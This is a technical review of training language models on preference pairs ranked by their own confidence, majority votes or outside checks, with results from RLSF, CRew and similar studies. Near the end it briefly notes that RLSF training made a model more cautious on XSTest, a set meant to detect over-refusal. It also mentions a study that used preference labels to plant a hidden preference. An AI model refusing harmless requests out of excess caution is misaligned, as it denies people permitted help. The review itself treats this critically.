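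A model can be well calibrated over meanings and still rank its responses badly by sequence probability. Suppose that on many prompts, a model gives one answer a total probability of 0.60, split evenly among 30 wordings, and another answer 0.40, split evenly between two. If the model is calibrated, the first answer is right on 60% of the prompts. But each of its wordings has a probability of only 0.02, compared with 0.20 for each wording of the second. Ranking by sequence probability therefore always puts the second answer first, so its pair accuracy is 40%, which is worse than guessing.

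### Evidence from reasoning tasks

Huang and colleagues tested their assumption that likely responses are good ones on seven models and six tasks. The models were four from Microsoft's Phi family, a small Llama, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, logic puzzles, and college-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. For each question, they sampled up to 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest sequence log-probability (best-of-N).

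Choosing the response with the highest confidence beat choosing one at random for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding only for some combinations, though every model improved on at least one task and every task improved for at least one model. Greedy decoding is the more demanding comparison because random sampling at a temperature of 1 regularly produces unlikely errors. Picking the likeliest of 50 responses avoids many of those errors, even if it can't distinguish a sound solution from a plausible mistake.

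The gains mostly levelled off after 10 or 20 responses, and in some cases accuracy fell with more responses. Huang and colleagues found two reasons. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B, were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be useful. In other cases, such as GPT-3.5 on grade-school problems, the likeliest responses were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Length-normalised scores and majority voting generally gave larger gains.

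They also found that right responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination they examined. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the comparison pools responses to different questions. Easy questions tend to have short solutions that are mostly right, which alone could produce the pattern. The best-of-N results do compare responses to the same question, but they only test the top-ranked response, which becomes the chosen response in a pair.

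*Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested answer-span confidence under the name CRew, defined as the mean probability of the tokens in the final answer. With 16 responses per MATH500 question from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing by this score gave 72.2% accuracy, and choosing by whole-response perplexity gave 55.8%. The same model scored 71.2% without any selection in another of the paper's tests, so answer confidence may have added only about a point, while perplexity made accuracy much worse.

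The gap was larger on RewardMATH, a benchmark in which a scorer must pick the one correct solution out of ten. Answer confidence picked it 27.1% of the time and perplexity 2.1%, compared with 10% by chance. A result so far below chance means that perplexity was systematically wrong, not just noisy. The solutions come from 14 other models, so perplexity may have favored those written in a familiar style. Responses sampled from the policy itself should vary less in style, so the problem is probably smaller in confidence ranking than on this benchmark.

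Answer confidence also worked better in models that were better at mathematics. Across eight Llama and Qwen models, the correlation between accuracy on MATH and the RewardMATH score was 0.83. This is consistent with the weak Llama model's failure in the best-of-N tests. It is also a problem for self-training, because the models that most need to improve have the least reliable rankings. Confidence may also be unreliable in stronger models when the problems are hard. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's P(True) had a correlation with correctness of only 0.19 on 50 hard science questions and 0.12 on 50 competition problems. These samples are small, and the correlations compare answers to different questions, so they are only indirect evidence about ranking responses to the same question.

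For CRew-DPO, CRew's training variant, Du and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem and sorted them into chosen and rejected by comparing them with the reference answers. They used confidence only to select among these correctly labelled pairs, keeping those with the largest difference in confidence. After one round, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.2% to 75.0%, compared with 73.0% for DPO on randomly selected right and wrong solutions. CRew-DPO's accuracy fell to 71.4% after a second round. The experiment suggests that confidence can help select pairs, but it didn't test using confidence to label them.

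Another of their experiments is relevant to groups in which every response is correct. They trained Llama3-8B-Base on correct solutions to MATH problems, using either those with the highest confidence or those with the lowest. The low-confidence solutions produced the better model, regardless of which of three models computed the confidence. A different model wrote the solutions, and the training was supervised, so this result may not apply to DPO. But it suggests that among correct solutions, the one a confidence ranking would reject can be more useful for training.

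### Evidence from open-ended text

The most probable text is often bad in tasks with no single right answer, such as stories, summaries and conversation. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked 146 crowdworkers to rate GPT-2 continuations. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a sensible continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. The two are similar in length, so brevity doesn't explain the difference in log-probability.

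The trap matters less when groups are small. Zhang and colleagues report that fewer than 0.5% of random samples had a log-probability above the turning point. At that rate, a group of eight would contain such a response at most 4% of the time, compared with up to 63% for a group of 200. In most small groups, all the responses would fall below the turning point, where likelier text was better on average. But training on the rankings moves the policy towards the range above the turning point, where likelier text was not better on average.

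Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They argue that people expect text to carry a certain amount of information, which they measure as negative log-probability. Text with too little is dull, and text with too much is hard to follow. The right amount should be close to the model's entropy, the average negative log-probability of its own random samples, so good text should be about as probable as a typical sample.

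They tested this on stories from GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, another language model, with five annotators per text. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings than those outside it. In story generation, the worst-rated texts tended to be too probable, even after dividing by length. Some of those texts came from methods that search for high-probability output, so random samples would probably show a weaker effect. Still, the result is a problem for the usual method of pairing the most and least probable responses. If log-probabilities follow a bell curve, the top and bottom of a group of eight lie on average 1.4 standard deviations from the mean, so a typical pair would have both responses outside the preferred band.

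In machine translation, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) found that the most likely translations hold so little of the total probability that the single likeliest one, the mode, is essentially arbitrary. Sharpening moves the policy towards the mode, which in translation models is often an empty string. Even if a model has only a one-in-a-million chance of stopping immediately, the empty response is over a thousand times as likely as a particular 200-token response in which each token has probability 0.9.

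Larger models still have this problem. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the single most likely response from a LLaMA model is often empty, especially for open-ended prompts, though when an instruction-tuned version's most likely response isn't empty, it is usually good. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) finds that in translation and short-story completion, the most likely outputs of a given length are fluent, as long as that length allows a complete sentence. Much of the problem in those tasks is therefore a bias towards short outputs. The repetition in Zhang and colleagues' examples shows that holding the length constant isn't always enough.

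The closest evidence for chat models comes from *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which measured how often a model gives the higher probability to the response that a preference dataset labels as better. On the AlpacaFarm validation set, four chat models with about 7 billion parameters did so 53% to 54% of the time with length-normalised probabilities and 40% to 42% of the time with sequence probabilities. Picking the response with the lower sequence probability would therefore have matched the labels more often than picking the one with the higher. Much of this is probably because people often prefer longer responses, which have lower sequence probabilities.

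All four models had already gone through preference training. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects a model's initial wrong rankings, because the loss can fall a lot while the worse response is still more likely. So a model trained on human preferences doesn't necessarily assign higher probability to the responses people prefer. The pairs came from existing datasets rather than the models themselves, so accuracy on a model's own samples could differ somewhat.

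The size of the probability difference can still be useful even though its direction is near-random. Diwan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on only the 31% of externally labelled pairs with the largest probability differences in either direction. It scored 7.80 on a chat benchmark, compared with 7.40 for training on all pairs.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, found that the correlation between probability and quality can change sign when responses are averaged over large collections. They sampled text from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with human feedback, and compared a reward model's scores with the text's log-probabilities under the model before that training. The rank correlation was 0.38 for single responses. For the averages of large collections sampled with different settings,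 the correlation was −0.93.

The reversal follows from the formula for the trained policy. Its log-probability for a response is $\log p(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, where $p$ is the earlier model and $r$ is the reward. This sum has nearly the same average in almost any large collection of samples from the policy, so a collection with a higher average $\log p$ must have a lower average reward. The positive correlation for single responses gives some support to ranking by a frozen scorer, although it pools responses to different prompts. The negative correlation for collections is a reason not to treat a rise in average log-probability as a sign that a model's output has improved.

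### Confident errors after post-training

Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several studies from 2026 find that this stage makes a model's confidence less trustworthy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Instruction tuning and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and calibration error by 15.8 points.

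They also showed models the same answer, presented either as the model's own or as the user's. Confidence, measured by P(True), was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own. That bias would matter a great deal for deciding whether to trust an answer, but less for ranking, because all responses in a group are the model's own and raising every score equally doesn't change their order.

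Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions and counted the wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the tuned versions made 10 to 35 times as many. Qwen3-8B's count rose from 50 to 1,768 after tuning. Its right answers at that confidence level also rose, from 1,885 to 5,140, but the share of its highly confident answers that were right fell from 97% to 74%.

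The chat format explains only part of the increase in confident errors. The tuned version of Mistral-7B made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, while the base model made 63. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes the rest to the training objective. Supervised training rewards a model for matching how often each answer occurs in the data, so an answer that is right 70% of the time should end up with a probability of about 0.7. Reinforcement learning and DPO reward the model for favouring the better response, and their objectives don't keep the probability from rising above 0.7.

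A model with worse calibration can still rank answers better. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B separated right from wrong answers slightly better than GLM-4-9B (AUROC 0.81 vs. 0.79) but had a larger calibration error (0.16 vs. 0.11). AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so it resembles pair accuracy with the answers to all questions pooled.

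The bigger concern is that post-training changes what a group contains. When Huang, Li and colleagues sampled ten new responses to each question that had produced a confident error, 68.4% of the errors were rigid, meaning the model kept giving the same false answer. Ranking such a group by confidence can only compare different wordings of one mistake. Pair accuracy excludes these groups, so it can be fairly high even when they are common.

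Measuring disagreement among the responses doesn't reliably catch these errors either. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are, had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but 0.51 on tuned ones, which is close to guessing. Huang, Li and colleagues had more success modifying DPO training to cap how far a pair's log-odds can grow, somewhat like IPO's fixed target. In experiments that trained Mistral-7B for several passes through the data, the modified version produced up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO.

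### What a higher probability indicates

In mathematics and other tasks with a short final answer, a higher probability is evidence that a response is correct, at least for models that can already solve most problems of that kind. This evidence is much stronger when the score covers only the answer tokens. A higher probability is only weak evidence that the reasoning is sound, and when two solutions are both correct, it may favor the one that is worse to train on.

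On factual questions, a model's confidence often reflects familiarity more than correctness. In tests by Huang, Li and colleagues, confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. A model can learn what form the answer to such a question should take without learning the answer itself.

A model's confidence also depends on how the prompt is worded. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment in which instruction-tuned models answered open-ended survey questions 200 times each. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named a top policy priority, the entropy of its answers was 2.08 with one fixed prompt and 4.15 with ten paraphrases. Changes to spacing and punctuation made almost no difference. Part of the model's apparent certainty therefore depended on the prompt's wording,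 and a response that ranks first under one phrasing could rank lower under another. Averaging each response's score over several paraphrases might help, but it would require more scoring.

In open-ended writing, a higher probability mostly means that a response is more typical, and people value typicality only up to a point. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) separates typicality from preference using online discussions in which people both wrote the responses and voted on them. Giving popular responses more weight in training made models better at predicting votes but worse at predicting what people would write. Assigning the same weights at random hurt the prediction of human writing at least as much, so uneven weighting alone can explain that loss, though not the better prediction of votes.

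The bias toward brevity affects any task in which response lengths vary and the score is a sum. It is also the easiest of these biases to detect without labels, since a developer only has to compare the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses.

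## Experiments that trained on confidence-ranked pairs

The most direct test of confidence ranking is Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback (RLSF), which van Niekerk and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026. Its labels come entirely from the model's confidence in its own answers. Accuracy mostly rose with PPO training and mostly fell with DPO training.

### How RLSF makes and uses its pairs

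RLSF generates ten responses per question, each starting with a different first token, and ranks them by the model's confidence in the answer span to build its pairs. Van Niekerk and colleagues use ten because Wang and Zhou saw little benefit from more.

The experiments use these pairs in two ways. DPO trains the policy directly on the stored pairs. PPO first requires a reward model, which is a copy of the base model trained on the pairs to output a score instead of a token. The policy then writes new responses at a temperature of 0.7, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely while a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes. For the pens problem, DPO therefore uses only the original ten responses, while PPO also uses responses the policy writes later.

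They tested three small models. Gemma 2 2B is a general chat model, Phi-2 is an older model from Microsoft, and the third is a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra training on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1. MultiArith and GSM8K contain arithmetic word problems, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and ARC Easy tests elementary science. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with calibration error in brackets.

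| Model and test | Untrained | Most confident of ten | RLSF with PPO | RLSF with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 53.67 (42.86) | 58.52 (41.46) | 58.62 (41.92) | 50.73 (38.15) |
| Qwen, MultiArith | 79.44 (20.75) | 77.77 (22.22) | 78.06 (18.35) | 71.62 (25.12) |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 85.57 (12.24) | 89.18 (10.94) | 88.14 (12.54) | 84.74 (17.43) |
| Gemma, MultiArith | 98.12 (7.43) | 99.01 (4.12) | 98.83 (7.81) | 96.13 (10.52) |
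| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.46 (25.12) | 58.91 (23.11) | 61.13 (19.64) | 59.79 (30.91) |
| Gemma, ARC Easy | 96.96 (16.12) | 96.28 (3.03) | 97.04 (5.12) | 97.05 (18.83) |

The second column gives results without training, when the model writes ten responses and a program picks the most confident one. In the other results columns, the model writes one response using greedy decoding.

### Accuracy after training

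PPO raised accuracy in five of the six tests, and DPO in two. The PPO results closely follow those from picking the most confident of ten responses. On GSM8K, picking raised Qwen's accuracy by 4.85 points and PPO raised it by 4.95. On MultiArith, both lowered Qwen's accuracy. ARC Easy is the only test where they changed accuracy in opposite directions, and both changes were under one point.

The trained model does about as well with one response as the untrained model does when the best of ten is chosen by ranking. This fits the idea that training reduces the need to generate and rank several responses. A developer could therefore predict the effect of training by first testing the selection rule on questions with known answers.

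Some of the changes are too small to interpret. Qwen's untrained score on MultiArith corresponds to 143 correct answers out of 180, the size of a commonly used test split. If that split was used, the drop after PPO training is two or three problems. The gain on GSM8K is much larger, but the tables give single figures without error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

The gain on GSM8K may also have little to do with how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Qwen started 32 points behind Gemma, despite having more than three times as many parameters and extra training in reasoning. Some of its errors may have been formatting failures, such as running out of room before stating an answer. Picking from ten responses gives the model more chances to finish, and the PPO runs had a setting that favoured short responses. Both could have raised accuracy by reducing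 these failures.

That setting is the discount factor. The reward arrives at the last token of a response, and the discount shrinks its value by 2% for every token before that. At 100 tokens from the end, the reward counts for 13% of its full value, so a good answer gets more reward if it is short. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K was 85.57% before training, 87.13% after PPO without the discount, and 88.14% after PPO with it, so the discount explains only part of the gain. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not report the same comparison for Qwen.

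### Confidence after training

Van Niekerk and colleagues present better calibration as a main benefit of RLSF. The calibration error fell in four of the six tests with PPO but rose in five of the six with DPO.

The figures for Phi-2 suggest why. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding its accuracy to its calibration error gives a rough estimate of its average confidence. For Phi-2 on CommonsenseQA, this estimate is 80% before training, 81% after PPO and 91% after DPO. PPO made the model more accurate with almost no change in its confidence, while DPO raised confidence about twice as much as accuracy. DPO's effect would be expected from a loss that keeps widening the gap between two responses.

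Xie and colleagues also found that DPO worsened calibration in Qwen3-4B. But they used wrong labels or empty strings as the rejected responses, so their experiment shows only that the problem isn't specific to confidence ranking.

Qwen's results on GSM8K show that calibration error can fall without confidence becoming more sensible. PPO raised accuracy by almost 5 points but lowered the error by less than 1 point. If confidence had stayed the same, the error would have fallen by about as much as accuracy rose, so the model probably became more confident too.

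Training can also lower confidence in a wrong answer. One CommonsenseQA question asks what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject. Before training, a model assigned a probability of 0.993 to the wrong answer, "fatigue", and 0.004 to the right answer, "knowledge". After RLSF, the probabilities were 0.712 and 0.138. Sharpening the model's answer distribution on this question alone would have made "fatigue" even more likely, so the change must have come from what the model learned on other questions. The model still answered "fatigue", and this is a single example chosen to illustrate an improvement.

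### Why PPO may have done better than DPO

Confidence labels contain many mistakes, but a reward model may average some of them out. For example, if responses that show their working reach a confident answer on most questions, the reward model can learn to score such responses higher even when a particular pair is mislabelled. DPO can learn such patterns too, but it also trains the policy directly on each mislabelled pair. PPO then uses the reward model to score the policy's current responses, while the DPO pairs become outdated as the policy changes.

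Training settings may also explain DPO's poor results. Van Niekerk and colleagues ran DPO for five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005, the same rate they used for PPO. Xie and colleagues used a rate one-twentieth as high for DPO. The right rate depends on the training set-up, but five passes at a high rate could easily overfit to noisy labels. DPO also has no discount factor. The experiments don't vary these factors one at a time, so they show that this DPO set-up worked badly, but not whether one with a lower learning rate or fewer passes would work.

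### The reward models and the RewardBench result

The reward models offer a more direct check on the labels. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested these models on the mathematics part of RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which people have marked the better response. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model | What it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| URM, Llama 3.1 8B | human preferences | 97.00% |
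| AfD, Qwen 2.5 7B | example answers | 89.29% |
| AfD, Gemma 2 2B | example answers | 73.12% |
| RLSF, Qwen 2.5 7B | the model's confidence | 76.13% |
| RLSF, Gemma 2 2B | the model's confidence | 81.43% |

The confidence-based models are clearly better than chance, and the Gemma one even beats the version that learned from example answers. But they make six to eight times as many errors as URM.

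Van Niekerk and colleagues reply that RewardBench scores do not predict how useful a reward model is for training. They point out that Qwen scored 74.13% on MultiArith after PPO with URM and 78.06% after PPO with their own reward model. Qwen scored 79.44% before PPO, so neither reward model helped in this example. Their case is stronger on GSM8K, where Qwen scored 46.82% with URM and 58.62% with RLSF. Gemma also scored higher with RLSF than with URM on both arithmetic tests.

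A high benchmark score didn't lead to successful training here. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* reports a related result for DPO. It compared two rules for ranking the same pool of responses with the same critic, and trained one model on 4,000 pairs from each rule, keeping the rest of the training identical. One model scored 0.758 on a measure based on 16 attempts per problem, and the other scored 0.596.

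But the comparison with URM doesn't show that confidence is the better training signal. URM lowered accuracy in all four arithmetic tests, possibly because the PPO settings suited it badly or because it rewarded some feature unrelated to correctness. The RLSF reward models also had two advantages unrelated to confidence. They started from the same weights as the policy, and they trained on prompts from the tested tasks. A fairer comparison would train a second reward model on the same ten responses per question, labeled using the answer key. GSM8K comes with answers, so this would have taken little extra work.

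### Earlier work on factual accuracy

Before RLSF, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) turned confidence into preference pairs in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They wanted to reduce false statements in short biographies and answers to medical questions. They scored each claim separately because such text contains many claims and its total probability depends heavily on style.

The program uses GPT-3.5 to split a response into individual claims and turn each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A Llama-1 model with 7 billion parameters then answers the question 20 times, and the program groups matching answers. If the largest group has 14 answers, the claim gets a confidence of 0.7. A response's score is the average confidence of its claims. The program pairs each response with every other response to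 the same prompt, labels the higher-scoring one as chosen, and trains with DPO. With ten biographies for each of 296 people, this gives up to 13,320 pairs.

This score adds up all the ways of saying "cello", so the confidence in one answer isn't split across its different wordings. It relies partly on other models, though. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and Llama-1 supplies the confidence even when the model being trained is Llama-2.

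The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect facts per response, as counted by an automatic checker that uses Wikipedia. The last column shows the results when that kind of checker, instead of confidence, was used to label the pairs.

| Model and task | Correct / incorrect before | Correct / incorrect after | Share correct, before → after | Share correct with Wikipedia labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
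| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 10.6 / 2.9 | 56.8% → 78.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 12.3 / 6.9 | 63.0% → 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 70.1% → 84.6% | 89.5% |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 63.5% → 70.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-2-Chat, biographies | 19.0 / 6.4 | 20.9 / 4.8 | 74.8% → 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat, medical | 9.6 / 5.5 | 10.3 / 5.7 | 63.6% → 64.5% | 68.2% |

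The share of correct facts rose in every case, and by a lot in biographies. Much of the gain for Llama-1 came from stating fewer facts. Its biographies lost about nine incorrect facts and three correct ones, nearly half the total. That may be worthwhile in a biography, but a score that averages over claims rewards a model for leaving out anything it is unsure of. On medical questions, the number of incorrect facts rose slightly for Llama-1 and Llama-2-Chat.

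Labels based on Wikipedia did 2 to 8 points better in every row. Human raters confirmed the improvement only for the Wikipedia version, so the evidence for confidence labels comes only from the automatic checker.

More recent work on factual accuracy has used outside labels. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) builds DPO pairs with an automatic fact-checker, and *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds true-or-false labels to ordinary preference data. The 2025 paper reports that more factual responses tend to be shorter, so DPO training led to much shorter answers. Tian and colleagues don't compare their method with ranking by length, a comparison that would show how much of the gain comes from brevity.

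### Pairs from likely and unlikely text

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, ran one of the few experiments that include reversed pairs. For each document, they generated the chosen summary with beam search, which keeps and extends several of the most likely partial texts at every step, and the rejected summary by random sampling. They didn't compute a confidence score, but because beam search looks for text with a high sequence log-probability, the pairs should nearly always match a ranking by that score.

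The researchers started with a version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J that had already been trained on human-written summaries. They drew the rejected samples at a temperature of 5, which produces mostly irrelevant text. Their main measure was AlignScore, an automatic estimate of how well the source document supports the summary.

| Chosen summary | Rejected summary | AlignScore after training |
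|---|---|---|
| no preference training | no preference training | 89.21 |
| beam search | random sample | 91.61 |
| greedy | random sample | 90.57 |
| random sample | beam search | 87.59 |
| beam search | greedy | 51.96 |

The normal pairs improved the model and the reversed pairs made it worse, so the direction of the labels mattered, and the gain didn't come simply from training on the model's own text. But the ranking was easy, because the beam-search summaries scored about 89 and the random samples about 25. Most samples in a confidence-ranked group would be much closer in quality.

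In the last row's experiment, beam search and greedy decoding often gave nearly the same summary, and training on such pairs ruined the model. This fits the earlier analysis, in which DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly identical.

Training also gave only 58% of the improvement that beam search gave without training. With greedy decoding, AlignScore rose from 83.54 to 86.82 after training, while the untrained model reached 89.21 with beam search. A user who has enough compute for beam search would do better to use it on the untrained model than to train the model and decode greedily.

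The gains varied for other models. On the same Reddit summaries, training raised AlignScore with beam search from 87.85 to 92.12 for Mistral-7B, but only from 84.92 to 85.33 for LLaMA2-7B. When GPT-3.5 compared greedy summaries from GPT-J before and after training, it chose the trained model's only 51.3% of the time, so being better supported by the source hardly affected how it judged the summaries overall.

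### GEM starts from human labels

*GEM* (Zhao, Bai and Zhao, 2025) describes a method in which a model ranks its own reasoning by entropy. Training starts with 3,000 human preference pairs, although the paper says the method needs no external supervision. The model first learns to imitate the preferred answer in each pair, then generates and ranks its own responses. The results therefore show what confidence ranking can add to a small set of human labels.

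For each prompt, the model writes five responses with step-by-step reasoning. Their score is

$$S(y) = -H_{\mathrm{final}}(y) + \lambda\, H_{\mathrm{top}}(y)$$

$H_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the entropy at the final answer, and $H_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the average entropy of the most uncertain tokens in the response. The first term rewards a confident answer, and the second rewards uncertainty earlier in the response, on the theory that a model should consider alternatives before it settles on an answer. Ordinary confidence ranking would penalise that uncertainty.

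One experiment removed one term at a time to measure what each contributed. It trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a rule that makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

| Ranking | GSM8K accuracy | Agreement with medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 48.3% | 70.5% |
| Uncertain reasoning only | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| Confident answer only | 52.7% | 75.0% |
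| Both terms | 55.6% | 78.2% |

The third row is the closest to confidence ranking, and it beat training on human pairs alone by about 4 points on both tests. The best result came from using both terms, which suggests that the response with the highest confidence from start to finish isn't the best one to learn from. Using both terms with DPO instead of GEM's own training rule gave scores of 53.4% and 73.0%.

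These gains are hard to interpret because the tables don't include the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The weakest baseline, a version already trained to imitate the preferred answers, solved 40.1% of GSM8K. If this first stage of training damaged the model's arithmetic, some of GEM's gain could come from recovering lost ability. The paper also defines the reward in its training rule in two different ways, one using the entropy score and the other using the log-probability of the whole response, which can rank responses differently.

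### Recent methods that give confidence a smaller role

Several other methods use a model's confidence to help build training pairs but choose the better response at least partly by another signal. CRew-DPO uses the answer key, and *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) uses the model's judgment of its own reasoning. *GFRIEND* (2025), which builds a reward model from a few examples, is closer to plain confidence ranking because it turns the perplexity of sampled reasoning into a preference score.

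*CAT* (2026) combines self-certainty with correctness and length to make reasoning models more efficient. It prefers the shorter of two correct responses. If both are wrong, it prefers the longer one, so that the model reasons for longer on hard problems. Confidence affects how strong a preference each pair represents. The rule is sensible for groups of responses that are all correct or all wrong, but applying it requires knowing which groups those are.

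In *G-Zero* (2026), a model answers a question once with a hint and once without, and the answer with the hint is always the chosen response. Log-probabilities are used only to filter the pairs, keeping the half with the smaller shift between the two answers. *G-Zero* argues that pairs with a large shift are too easy to tell apart and pull the policy too far from the reference model. Pairing the most confident response with the least confident one instead selects for the largest gap.

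*Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus* (2026) needs no answer key, but it ranks programs by agreement in their behaviour instead of by token probabilities.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Non-Human-Like Reasoning Path Preference Optimization*, use the model's confidence to choose where in a response to make a comparison. They found that in about 75% of wrong solutions, the first error came after the model's least confident token. Their program returns to that token and tries the eight most likely alternatives, and a reward model picks the best and the worst. The policy continues from each, producing a pair of responses that are identical up to the uncertain point. This is a good use of confidence scores, which can show where the model is uncertain but not always which option is right.

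### Missing comparisons

None of the RLSF results include a run with random or reversed labels, though both are easy to add. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study on a different subject, trained models on the same 5,000 pairs with the original labels, with half of the labels swapped at random, and with all of them swapped. It also ran supervised training on only the chosen responses. For confidence ranking, random labels would show how much of a gain comes from the training process itself, and supervised training would show whether the rejected responses add anything. The random pairs that Oh and colleagues used can't serve as the random-label control, because an outside judge labelled them.

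Repeating the training with reversed labels can expose results that only look like successes. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) used preference labels to try to pass on a liking for a particular animal. After DPO, the model trained to prefer lions won 96% of comparisons against a control, but only 4% when the labels were swapped. The panda model won 44% with the original labels and 28% with the swapped ones, so it lost to the control more often than not in both cases.

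Lowering the temperature is another simple alternative, because it also makes a model favour its likelier responses. The RLSF experiments include the extreme case. Their untrained models decode greedily, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero, so a general drop in randomness can't explain PPO's gains over them. Tian and colleagues include no such comparison, and a biography written at a lower temperature might contain fewer unlikely claims without any training.

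The range of tasks is narrow too. RLSF's main tests all have a short answer that a program can find, except XSTest, a set of prompts that check whether a model is too quick to refuse harmless requests. GPT-4o preferred the responses of models trained on arithmetic or everyday knowledge about half the time, so that training made little difference. It preferred the responses of models trained on XSTest's own prompts 63% of the time. Van Niekerk and colleagues describe this as reinforcing caution and suggest that it improves safety, but XSTest is meant to detect excessive caution, so a more cautious model isn't necessarily better on it.

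None of the models in RLSF, GEM or the factuality and summarisation experiments has more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models may rank their answers better, since Du and colleagues found that answer confidence was more reliable in models that were better at mathematics. They may also have less to gain, as Gemma did on ARC Easy, where it was already right 97% of the time. Lu and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model, whose GSM8K accuracy rose from 90.0% to 90.6%, but they used a reward model to choose the better response in each pair. Van Niekerk and colleagues say that their method still needs testing on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

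## Ranking by agreement, self-judgement or a second model

DPO requires only a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, so a developer can keep the sampling and pairing steps of confidence ranking and replace the score. Some replacements use the same model in a different way, and others use information from outside it.

### Agreement between samples

A majority vote scores a response by counting how many of the sampled responses reach the same final answer. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, built preference pairs from such votes and called the method ScPO. For $k$ responses to a prompt, the vote for response $y$ is

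$$V(y) = \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y_m) = \mathrm{ans}(y)\big]$$

The program picks the chosen response at random from those with the most common answer, and the rejected one from those with the least common answer. It skips the prompt if the most common answer has too few votes. It then multiplies each pair's loss by the vote margin, $w = (V(y_w) - V(y_l))/k$. If five of eight responses to the pens problem give 29, two give 31 and one gives 15, the program chooses a response with 29 over the one with 15 and gives the pair a weight of 0.5.

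The share of votes for an answer estimates its total probability over all wordings and lines of reasoning:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{y:\ \mathrm{ans}(y) = a} \pi(y \mid x)$$

Voting fixes the problem of many wordings. In the earlier example with 30 right wordings and two wrong ones, eight votes favour the right answer 59% of the time, tie 23% of the time and favour the wrong answer 17% of the time, whereas sequence probability ranked the wrong answer first in every mixed pair. Response length doesn't affect the ranking either, because the vote counts only final answers.

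If all eight responses agree, voting gives a margin of zero and the group has no effect on training, whereas a confidence ranking would still produce a pair. Voting should therefore exclude many of the rigid errors that Huang, Li and colleagues found after post-training. As training made the answers more uniform, though, Prasad and colleagues drew eight more responses at a temperature of 1.2 to find one to reject. Some of the errors may then return, because a mistake that is unanimous at the normal temperature can become the chosen response.

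When the model's most common answer is wrong, voting tends to select it, and more samples make this more likely because they identify the most common answer more reliably. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, the wrong answer wins the vote 59% of the time with eight samples and about 93% of the time with 64. Weighting pairs by the vote margin then gives the most influence to the mistakes that the model makes most consistently. If five of the eight responses about pens give 15, two give 29 and one gives 31, the pair is 15 over 31, which leaves out the correct answer.

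Prasad and colleagues tested ScPO on the Llama-3 8B base model, with eight responses per problem. The table shows each method's percentage accuracy with greedy decoding after two rounds of training.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
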